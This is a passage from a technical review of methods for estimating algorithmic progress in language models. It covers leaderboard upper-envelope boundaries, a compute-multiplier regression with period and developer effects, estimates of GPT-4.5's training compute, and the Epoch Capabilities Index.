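On the first four benchmarks, fewer than 1% of later models beat the earlier boundary. About 4.8% did on MATH Level 5, where the boundary moved in all three comparisons. IFEval's average is mostly due to the first comparison, where the error was −6.7 points. In the last comparison, the error was +1.9 points, so the boundary had stopped rising. Assigning models to periods at random shrinks the difference in coverage between the two groups of benchmarks from 3.9 points to 0.9, so most of the difference depends on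 when the models came out.

The best attainable scores on MATH Level 5 changed mostly at medium and high compute. Zhang and colleagues see the same pattern in newer models, where the boundary rises mainly at the high-compute end, with little sign of general improvement below it. A single compute multiplier can't describe this change because the curve didn't shift in parallel. If the pattern reflects better methods, their benefit grows with scale.

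Zhang and colleagues also reduced the six scores to a few underlying factors, as Ruan and colleagues had done with different benchmarks. Three factors account for about 95% of the variation between models, but only the first has a boundary that clearly rises with compute. The boundaries of the other two are almost flat, so models differ in ways that are hard to predict from the compute used to train their base models.

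### How much movement the test could miss

The coverage results on the four stable benchmarks establish only that later models rarely score above the old boundary. Even a coverage error below 2 points doesn't show that the boundary closely matches the new models, because coverage can't exceed 100%, so a boundary that is too high can never have an error above +2 points. A horizontal line at a score of 100% would have an error of exactly 2 points in every bin, slightly better than the sigmoid's average of 2.2. Its pinball loss would be much worse, because that measure penalises a curve for being far above the data.

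Averaged over the compute bins, the share of models above the curve was roughly two to four times as high in the next period as in the period used to fit it, though always below 1%. Some increase is normal when any fitted curve is tested on new data.

Three months is also a short time for methods to improve. If algorithms advance at 2.8× a year, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume, a quarter's progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.3. With the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues estimate for MMLU-Pro, that would raise a score near the middle of the curve by about 2 points. The smoothing alone can shift a boundary by more than that, so the quarterly test could easily miss progress at this pace, and a stable boundary is weak evidence against such progress.

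The first period also hides progress made within it, because it pools all models up to June 2024. A boundary through the top 2% mostly reflects the best of these models, which are likely to be recent, so the first curve already includes any improvement before mid-2024.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a longer test, on about 2,400 open models that were released between April 2024 and March 2026 and weren't on the leaderboard. They published the results as a dataset called Proteus-2k. The boundaries fitted to the leaderboard still lay above the best of these scores, with the main exceptions on MATH Level 5. At 2.8× a year, the MMLU-Pro boundary should have risen by up to 8 points in the year after the leaderboard closed, so this test is better evidence of stability than the quarterly comparisons.

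But most of the additional models also come from old bases. Zhang and colleagues break down 1,346 of them by base. Only 171 build on the three listed bases released around the time the leaderboard closed or later (Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3 3B), and another 124 fall under "others". At least 78% are therefore versions of older bases such as Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5. This makes them a good test of whether another year of post-training could improve results from the same bases, but a much poorer test of whether someone starting from scratch in 2026 could achieve more with 10²⁴ FLOP.

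The leaderboard's first version, which used other benchmarks, gave quite different results. Zhang and colleagues also divided its history into four periods and found large gains between the first two on several tests, including GSM8K (school mathematics) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). By the third period all the tests had saturated, and more compute still clearly helped only on MMLU. Open LLM Leaderboard's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that some developers' fine-tuning data included GSM8K and TruthfulQA. A boundary can evidently rise sharply and then level off for reasons that have little to do with general ability.

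### Ranked options and written answers

Zhang and colleagues describe mathematical reasoning as the main exception to stability. However, the two benchmarks that moved, IFEval and MATH Level 5, also share a format. According to Hugging Face, both require the model to write an answer, while the four stable benchmarks are multiple choice.

The leaderboard ran its tests with a program called the LM Evaluation Harness. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which uses the same program for a mathematics test, explains how the program handles multiple-choice questions for open models. The program calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option, given the question, and takes the most probable option as the answer. The model generates no text, so it can't work through the problem first.

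Ranking answer options by probability, instead of prompting a model for an answer, can lower scores considerably. *HEAD-QA v2* (2025) compared the two approaches on exam questions for healthcare professionals and found notably lower accuracy with ranking. It attributes part of the drop to scoring each option on its own, which prevents a model from eliminating wrong answers.

Better post-training may therefore have improved reasoning in ways that four of the six tests couldn't measure. BBH and MuSR also require several steps of reasoning, yet their boundaries stayed stable. That fits an explanation based on answer format better than one based on reasoning in general. Mathematics may also have improved faster than other kinds of reasoning, or developers may have aimed more of their training at it. Six benchmarks are too few to distinguish these explanations, but rerunning BBH and MuSR with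 written answers would help.

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions shows the same division. Post-training raises scores most on IFEval and MATH Level 5 and much less on the other four tests. Since the models in later periods are largely the same bases with newer post-training, the boundary moved on exactly the tests where post-training makes a large difference.

### From the oldest models to the newest

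Zhang and colleagues also fit a model that covers the whole span of their data, from 2022 to 2026, and it gives a much less static picture. It uses the number of parameters in place of compute:

log-odds of attainable score = α + β × x + φ(t) + δ × g + θ × x × g

Here x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, and φ(t) is a smooth trend over time. The variable g is 0 for early models and 1 for late ones, so both the level and the effect of size can change. The effect of size is β for early models and β + θ for late ones.

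| Benchmark | Attainable score with 13 billion parameters, earliest | Same, latest | Effect of size, earliest | Effect of size, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 0.00 | 0.47 |

On MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable benchmarks, the best score attainable with 13 billion parameters more than tripled. Part of the reason is that developers now train small models on far more text than they used to, so models of the same size use more training compute. With the number of parameters fixed, training on ten times as many tokens takes ten times the compute.

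A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. After correcting for the 10% that guessing earns, the rise from 15% to 52% adds 2.7 to the log-odds. With the slope from Mertens and colleagues, ten times as much text would add 0.79, just under a third of the total. The total is uncertain because the starting score is close to chance, and the slope comes from a fit to average scores, not the best ones. Still, explaining the whole rise with compute alone would require several thousand times as much text.

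The stable boundary and the large rise can both be real if most of the improvement on MMLU-Pro came before mid-2024, and the scores fit that explanation. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. At that compute, the leaderboard boundary is already at 56%, slightly above the 52% for the latest models of that size. On MATH Level 5, the leaderboard boundary is at 54% and the latest models reach 94%, so much of the improvement there probably came after mid-2024.

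The effect of size also grew on both benchmarks, which suggests that newer methods make better use of scale. The value of 0.00 for early models on MMLU-Pro is suspect, though, because it implies that larger models had no advantage. The equation uses the log-odds of the raw score with no term for guessing, so when even the best scores are only a few points above chance, small and large models score almost the same and the fitted effect of size shrinks. Some of the apparent steepening on MMLU-Pro may therefore come from the floor that guessing puts under its scores. MATH Level 5 has no such floor, so its increase needs another explanation.

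### What the upper envelope leaves out

A developer with a fixed budget can use the boundary to plan. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer with very good post-training and an existing type of base model can reasonably hope for about 56% on MMLU-Pro, while the median of 41% is closer to what a typical developer gets. The gap is wider on MATH Level 5, where the boundary is 54% and the median is 21%. The boundary can also rise without typical models improving, since a few skilled teams are enough to move it.

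The boundary depends on which models are in the data. If a new family of base models is added, or if leaked questions inflate the scores of more than a few models, the curve can rise without any general advance in methods. The top 2% is also less meaningful when most of the models in a bin derive from one popular base model, because the curve then describes the best of many attempts to improve that model.

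Open models also don't show what scores the leading companies can attain. Zhang and colleagues fitted boundaries to a smaller set of frontier models, many of them closed. On the hardest subset of GPQA, scores rose clearly with compute, and a sigmoid fitted about as well as a spline. On MATH Level 5 and a mock mathematics competition, they found no gain from more compute.

The published curves are also unsuitable for calculating a compute multiplier, because the fitting procedure reduces the slope. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty of 0.001 times the square of the slope, mainly for numerical stability. Their formula adds this to the total loss over all models, but their released code adds it to the average loss, which makes the penalty 3,663 times as strong in the fit to the whole leaderboard. The slope on BBH is 0.37 with the penalty and 1.76 without it.

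Removing the penalty changes each of the six attainable scores at 10²⁴ FLOP by at most 2.5 points, because the curve's other parameters adjust to compensate. The slope can therefore change nearly fivefold with little effect on predicted scores, but a multiplier calculated from that slope would change greatly.

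## One regression with effects for period and developer

Unlike Zhang and colleagues' boundaries, a regression that estimates the slope and the shift together can give a compute multiplier. Mertens and colleagues fitted one to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimate that reaching a given score took 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024. They also conclude that compute growth explains most of the improvement at the frontier, but that conclusion depends on very uncertain estimates of the compute used for the largest closed models.

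Most of the scores come from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues used. Mertens and colleagues added 87 models from the leaderboard of TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro, and looked up training-token counts by hand. For a modified version of another model, they generally used the base model's token count. About 770 of the leaderboard models share 211 bases, so the data contain far fewer independent training runs than models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because the data don't cover the extra compute these models use to work through a problem before answering.

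### Parallel curves with different intercepts

The equation is

log-odds of the score = constant + b × z + period effect + developer effect + model effect

As before, z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The scores are corrected for guessing, and the ceiling is 100%. Each combination of period and developer has its own sigmoid, but all the sigmoids have the same slope b, so they are parallel.

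The first period runs to September 2023, the second to June 2024 and the third to March 2025. Period effects measure the shift from the first period, and Mertens and colleagues call this shift shared algorithmic progress. Ten major developers have their own effects. The others fall into three groups by their models' average compute, and the group with the least compute is the baseline. The model effect is what remains after the equation accounts for everything else.

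The developer effects remove part of the bias that Whitfill describes, in which a regression can attribute gains from better methods to compute. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter acknowledges this weakness in its author's earlier work, which assumed that every lab had equally good algorithms and data at any given time.

But a fixed effect removes only differences that stay constant. If a company improves its methods faster than its rivals while scaling up faster, the estimated slope is still too high. Mertens and colleagues had too few models to let the developer effects change over time. The 687 models from outside the ten major developers also share just three effects, although their makers surely differ in skill.

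### From a shift of 0.692 to a multiplier of 7.5

With the estimated slope of 0.789 and a last-period effect of 0.692, the multiplier is 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

The constant of −21.10 makes it possible to calculate scores as well. For a small developer using 10²⁴ FLOP in the first period, the log-odds are −21.10 + 0.789 × 24 = −2.16, which is a corrected score of 10%. With the same compute in the last period, the log-odds are −1.47, or 19%. Reaching 19% with first-period methods would have taken about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

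The standard errors are 0.192 for the slope and 0.128 for the shift. The published table doesn't show whether the two errors are independent. If they are, the 95% interval for the multiplier is about 2 to 25. The midpoints of the first and last periods are just over a year and a half apart, so a multiplier of 7.5 corresponds to roughly 3.5× a year.

Progress wasn't steady, though. The middle period's effect is 0.702, slightly larger than the last period's, so the curve's whole shift had happened by the middle period. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the MMLU-Pro boundary barely moved after mid-2024, but the confirmation is weak because the two studies share most of their data and both date a model by its release, even when its base model is much older.

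On MATH Level 5, the same method gives a multiplier of 11 instead of 7.5. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. The scores are also less comparable on this benchmark, because the leaderboard gave models four worked examples before each question, while the 11 models added from Epoch AI's data were given none.

### Differences between developers and between models

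The same formula turns a developer effect into a multiplier relative to the baseline group. The multipliers below follow from the published coefficients.

| Developer | Effect on log-odds (standard error) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 61 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 |
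| Qwen | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 |

Mertens and colleagues interpret these differences as evidence of a "secret sauce", or proprietary techniques. The ranking is hard to trust in detail. The effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their models used far more compute than most, so a small change in the slope greatly changes the score the equation predicts for them.

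The standard errors for Microsoft and Nvidia are misleadingly small for a different reason. When a developer has its own effect, its model effects must average zero, so standard errors clustered by developer leave out the chance variation among its models.

A multiplier may also be high because a larger model generated training data and its compute wasn't counted. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what such synthetic data can achieve.

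Individual models differ in efficiency by more than the 7.5-fold shift between periods. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times less compute for a given score than one at the 10th percentile, after accounting for developer and period. On MATH Level 5 the gap is 186-fold. Part of this variation comes from real differences in training, such as specialisation in one subject. But the model effect also includes any error in the compute estimates, so a model whose compute is overstated tenfold looks ten times less efficient than it is.

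Mertens and colleagues also use a Shapley decomposition to calculate how much of the variation in scores each term explains. Because the terms overlap, this method averages each term's contribution over every order in which the terms could be added to the regression. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, developer effects about 14% and model effects 47%. Period effects explain little, partly because compute varies much more. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, compared with a multiplier of 7.5 for period effects.

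### The frontier and the smallest models

To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The corrected score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%. They estimate that training compute rose from 10^23.9 to 10^27.6 FLOP, a 5,000-fold increase.

They also compare the first model from a major developer to exceed 15%, Google's Flan UL2, with the smallest one to do so later, Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The two models scored similarly, at 16.6% and 18.0%, but compute fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. If smaller developers are included, the reduction is almost 8,000-fold.

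| Source of the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (components are rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone accounts for more than the whole gain in score, and the model effect offsets the excess. The equation predicts about 15% for Llama 2 70B, half its actual score, and about 90% for GPT-4.5, somewhat above its actual score. This is partly expected, because the best model of a period is likely to be one that did unusually well for its compute.

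Mertens and colleagues summarise the result by saying that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance. The share was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These percentages describe the level of a score, so unlike the changes in log-odds, they depend on where one starts counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but starting at 10²¹ would give 62% and 83%.

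For small models, the gains came about equally from shared progress and from the difference between Google's and Nvidia's developer effects. Mertens and colleagues conclude that better methods matter most below the frontier. But both comparisons use the same equation and the same shared shift of 0.7. They differ mainly because one follows the highest score, which developers reached with far more compute, while the other holds the score nearly constant as compute falls. In the second case, something other than compute has to make up for the reduction in compute, whatever the model size.

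The 50-fold reduction also depends on how one counts Minitron's compute. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the result to imitate the original. The figure of 10^21.4 FLOP is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, and it leaves out the training of the larger model.

Some of the apparent gain of 2.5 in log-odds at the frontier may come from an easier test format. The Hugging Face leaderboard ranks the answer options by probability, which developers of closed models generally don't let outsiders do, so GPT-4.5 would have written its answers and could have reasoned first.

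### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4.5. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues rely on estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, which is written by Alan D. Thompson (2026), not the Neil Thompson who co-wrote the study. Alan Thompson combines several clues, including prices, chip supply and improvements on benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro. Inferring compute from benchmark scores makes the regression partly circular.

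Some of his estimates have proved accurate. He put xAI's Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters months before the company's chief executive confirmed that number. Even a correct parameter count can lead to a wrong compute estimate, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its parameters for each token. Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of up to 5 trillion parameters for GPT-4.5. If a model of that size used every parameter for each token, 10^27.6 FLOP would correspond to training on about 130 trillion tokens.

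Other evidence points to much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 35% of peak speed the training run would have used between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 10^27.6 FLOP in 165 days would have taken about 800,000 of these chips. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* suggests that GPT-4.5 may have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o. Using Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, that would be 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also within the range estimated from the hardware.

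Epoch AI's list of the largest models gives an even lower estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It was apparently inferred from benchmark scores, so it is also circular. The next table recalculates the frontier split with each estimate, keeping the study's slope and its period and developer effects unchanged.

| Estimate of GPT-4.5's compute | FLOP | Log-odds from compute | Left for the individual model |
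|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 4 × 10²⁷ | +2.9 | −1.3 |
| Hardware, high | 5 × 10²⁶ | +2.2 | −0.6 |
| Hardware, low | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | +1.7 | −0.1 |
| Epoch AI's list | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Compute remains the largest contributor in every row, but its share of the total gain of 2.5 falls to between 59% and 87%. The large negative model effect mostly disappears at the lower estimates, which suggests that it came largely from overstated compute. If the compute estimates for OpenAI's other models are also too high, then OpenAI's developer effect is too low, and more of the gain came from better methods.

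Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models and found that compute was still the main driver. The best model in this version is DeepSeek-V3, with a corrected score of 73.2%. They attribute +1.5 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, −0.3 to the developer and −0.7 to the individual model. These add up to 1.2, but their table gives a total of 2.5, and the scores imply 1.8.

The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is a bigger problem. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report (2024)* states that the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits (2025)*, a survey of language models, reports that the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using all the parameters in the standard formula gives 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the study's figure, while using only the active ones gives 10^24.5. With the lower number and the same slope, compute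 contributes only about +0.5 of the 1.8, less than shared progress. The +0.5 is rough, because correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the coefficients, but the rerun still doesn't establish that compute dominated.

The finding also covers only models that don't reason before answering. When Mertens and colleagues put the ten reasoning models back, frontier progress depended less on compute, although compute was still the largest factor. GPT-5, released later in 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks. Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute. It estimates that new post-training methods had cut the initial training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold.

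### Whether one slope is enough

A single multiplier requires the slope to be the same in every period. To test whether it was, Mertens and colleagues let the slope differ between periods. It was 0.64 in the first, 0.77 in the second and 0.80 in the third, and neither increase was statistically significant.

The test is too imprecise to show that the slope stayed the same. The slope's increase from the first period to the third is 0.16 with a standard error of 0.19, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of more than 0.5. Even the central estimates would matter if they were right, because a slope 25% steeper means the multiplier grows about 1.8-fold with every tenfold increase in the newer model's compute.

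*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* argues that a uniform multiplier is the wrong model because experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. It adds that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and might have found ones suited to smaller runs if compute had been scarce. The regression results are consistent with this view but do little to support it.

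The slope differs more clearly between small and large models. Mertens and colleagues ran the regression separately on the 122 models from major developers, then on the half with less compute and the half with more. They don't report multipliers for these groups, but the same formula gives them. The last column is a rough 95% range that treats the slope as known, so the true uncertainty is greater.

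| Models | Slope (standard error) | Shift by last period (standard error) | Multiplier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 (0.192) | 0.692 (0.128) | 7.5 | 3.6–16 |
| Major developers | 0.885 (0.142) | 0.307 (0.230) | 2.2 | 0.7–7 |
| Major developers, less compute | 1.096 (0.240) | 0.257 (0.468) | 1.7 | 0.25–12 |
| Major developers, more compute | 0.467 (0.116) | 0.799 (0.271) | 51 | 4–700 |

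For major developers as a whole, and for their smaller models, the data are consistent with no shared progress. The figure of 7.5 therefore depends heavily on the other developers, who made 85% of the models. Many of these other developers' models are presumably versions of the major developers' base models, so part of the shift may come from small developers getting access to better base models.

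The multiplier of 51 for larger models conflicts with the idea that better methods matter most below the frontier, but the low slope inflates it. With the slope of 0.885 for all major developers, the same shift would give a multiplier of 8. Diminishing returns to compute could explain the low slope. So could overstated compute for closed and mixture-of-experts models, which would stretch the upper end of the horizontal axis and make the curve look flatter than it is. Faulty test questions could also make it look flatter by lowering the highest scores.

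## Replacing benchmark scores with a capability index

Combining easy and hard tests into one scale gets around the ceiling of any single test, because the hard tests can still separate models that score near the maximum on the easy ones. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 language models on 38 benchmarks. They used it to estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

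### Linking tests through shared models

The scale rests on the equation for a single test introduced earlier:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a single capability value across all benchmarks, while difficulty and α vary by benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

A high score could mean that the model is strong or that the benchmark is easy. Models scored on several benchmarks help distinguish the two. If the same models do much worse on a new benchmark than on an old one, the new one is harder. Once we know how much harder, we can compare a model scored only on the old benchmark with one scored only on the new one. Scores exist for only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, so many comparisons depend on these shared models. Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.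 They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and values of α together by minimising the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The scores alone don't determine the capability scale. Adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every α. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its α to 1. This choice doesn't affect the compute multiplier, because the multiplier depends on a ratio of two quantities in the same capability units.

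On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The equation predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a gap of only 10 points. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2.1 and an α of 4, it predicts 12% and 90%.

The results don't depend much on which benchmarks go into the fit. The capability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year from 2023, and when Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, the median estimate was 0.54. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100% fitted the scores as well as the sigmoid did.

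### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains a continuously updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index has no maximum and, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, uses 41 benchmarks. It uses the same equation but different fixed points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the role of α with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. WeirdML is therefore useful over a wider range of models, while ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability more sharply.

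Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index when Anthropic released it in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering.

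Epoch AI refits all the scores together whenever it adds data, so a model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, three points below its November score. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method between those dates. Álvarez and Barry (2026) explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

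### Estimating the slope, then the shift

To get a compute multiplier, Ho and colleagues add the equation that links capability to compute:

capability = q + k × ln(training compute)

As before, q stands for the quality of a model's methods and k for the return on compute. The logarithm is natural, so k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. Multiplying k by 2.3 gives the gain from a tenfold increase.

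The first step is to estimate k within model families, where every model has the same recipe. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a line to the four models in each family and averaged the three slopes, which gave k = 0.168.

The second step uses this slope to calculate q for every model, by subtracting k × ln(training compute) from its capability. Among models that set a capability record when they came out, q rose by 0.297 a year. With natural logarithms, the annual multiplier is therefore

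exp(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

A rough check suggests that these estimates are consistent. Frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year, which at this slope adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units of capability a year. Better methods add another 0.297, for a total of 0.57 units a year, close to the 0.55 observed at the frontier.

Using each family's slope on its own gives very different multipliers. The compute column in the next table is calculated from the slope and 5× annual growth.

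| Family | Slope k | Annual gain from compute | Annual rise in q (95% interval) | Annual multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.30 (0.12–0.48) | 5 (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.26 (0.05–0.47) | 4 (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.40 (0.24–0.49) | 20 (7–50) |

The two annual gains add up to between 0.58 and 0.59 in every row. The slope barely changes this total and mainly affects how it is split between the two gains, which is the collinearity problem described earlier. Better methods account for 45% of the total with the Llama 2 slope and 67% with the Llama 3.1 slope.

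The multiplier varies much more than this share because a low slope raises it in both of the ways described earlier. With the LLaMA slope of 0.18 and a rise of 0.30, the formula gives 5.3. Lowering only the slope to 0.12 gives 12, and also increasing the rise to 0.40 gives 28 (the published figure of 20 comes from less heavily rounded inputs). In the other two estimates from this dataset, the lower slope also goes with the higher multiplier. The line through all the models has a slope of 0.22 and gave a multiplier of about 3, while the regression with release dates implies a slope of about 0.12 and gave about 20.

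The intervals in the table are also too narrow, because they include the uncertainty in how fast q rose but not the uncertainty in each family's slope, which is estimated from only four models.

Ho and colleagues also used a check that almost entirely avoids the slope. They compared models released at different times but trained with about the same amount of compute, within a factor of √2 of a chosen level. At fixed compute, capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. This median is somewhat higher than 0.297 and, with the average slope, would mean a multiplier of about 11. Ho and colleagues trust this method less because each comparison involves only 3 to 10 models.

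### Two meanings of the frontier

The multiplier of 6 describes the capability frontier, meaning the models that set capability records. Some of these models set records largely because their training runs were huge, and their methods may not have been the most efficient of their time. Ho and colleagues therefore also examine the frontier of algorithmic quality, meaning the models that set records for q. Along this frontier the multiplier is about 9 a year. The separate slopes give 8 for LLaMA, 4 for Llama 2 and 30 for Llama 3.1, and all the estimates together range from 3 to 40.

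A model can be far behind in capability and ahead in q. In an August 2026 table from Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3.2 has an ECI of 146.6 and xAI's Grok 4 has 147.1, but DeepSeek-V3.2 used an estimated 120 times less training compute, so its q was far higher. The size of the gap in q is uncertain because Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative. DeepSeek-V3.2 was well behind in capability when it came out in December 2025, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro already had a score of 153.4.

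The frontier of capability is the better guide to how much of the strongest models' capability comes from better methods. The frontier of algorithmic quality comes closer to the least compute that a given capability requires, but it is also more vulnerable to errors, because selecting the highest values of q favours models whose compute is understated or whose scores are inflated. Understating a model's compute tenfold raises its q by 0.39, which is more than a year of progress at 0.297 per year.

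### What the estimate leaves out

All three slopes come from one company's models, and none of the families includes a reasoning model. Yet in Ho and colleagues' data, every model that set a capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Applying the Llama slope to these models assumes they gain as much from extra training compute as Llama models do. The calculation also credits better methods with any improvement from letting a model compute longer before it answers, since that compute isn't on the horizontal axis.

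The slope for Llama 3.1 is the most doubtful of the three, and Ho and colleagues don't know why it is so low. Distillation could raise the capability of the smaller models and flatten the line, but as far as they know Meta didn't distil them. They are suspicious of the result but kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it. Averaging only the other two slopes would give about 0.19 and a multiplier of 4 to 5.

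Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from the main analysis, but it is often unclear which models were distilled. They mention that OpenAI's o3, one of the record-setters, may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5, and many recent models learned from unknown amounts of synthetic data. Keeping the distilled models adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15. The average slope becomes 0.1625 and the multiplier about 5, so whether to include distilled models matters much less than the choice of family.

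The method also assumes that k is the same for older and newer recipes. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough models trained at different scales to test this.

Giving each model a single number is also a considerable simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The single number still predicts most scores well, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explains 81% of the variation on average.

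Specialisation affects the multiplier if compute and better methods improve different abilities. Suppose larger Llama models mainly know more facts, while recent reasoning methods mainly improve mathematics and programming. The slope would then reflect factual knowledge, while the rise in q would reflect mathematics and programming, so dividing one by the other would not give the compute needed to match a newer model on either.

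Separate indices for each subject could help, but the existing ones can't be used to compare rates of progress between subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, all scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can therefore show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but not whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming.

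A high index score is also an imperfect guide to how well a model does practical work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

The multiplier is hard to update because compute estimates are scarce. The August 2026 table gives no training compute for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5, two of the strongest models in it. The index can show that such models are more capable than their predecessors, but nobody can calculate q without knowing their training compute.

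### Whether the curve still levels off

Most of the levelling-off in single-benchmark curves disappears on the index. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with log training compute. They fitted the scale using only benchmark scores, without data on compute or release dates, so this result isn't built into it. Much of the flattening on individual tests therefore comes from a shortage of hard questions.

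But that line mixes generations, so it doesn't show that the return on compute is constant when methods stay the same. At the average slope, compute adds about 0.27 units a year at the frontier and better methods add about 0.30. If the contribution from compute halved while that from methods rose to 0.43, capability would keep growing at the same rate and the plot would stay straight.

Lines within a single family are better evidence, and Ruan and colleagues found that general ability rises almost linearly with log compute within families. But four models are too few to show a gentle bend. Llama 3.1, the newest of the three families and the one with the largest training runs, has a low slope. Diminishing returns could explain this, but something particular to that family could explain it equally well.

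Whether the line is straight also depends on how the scale defines equal steps. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shape. If the hard tests have a different shape from the easy ones, the fit will stretch or compress the upper part of the scale, and a straight line may become slightly curved.

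For the best models, the index still depends on tests they haven't mastered. The current version includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for the range of possible scores on each test. As models improve, Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks so that the best ones still qualify.

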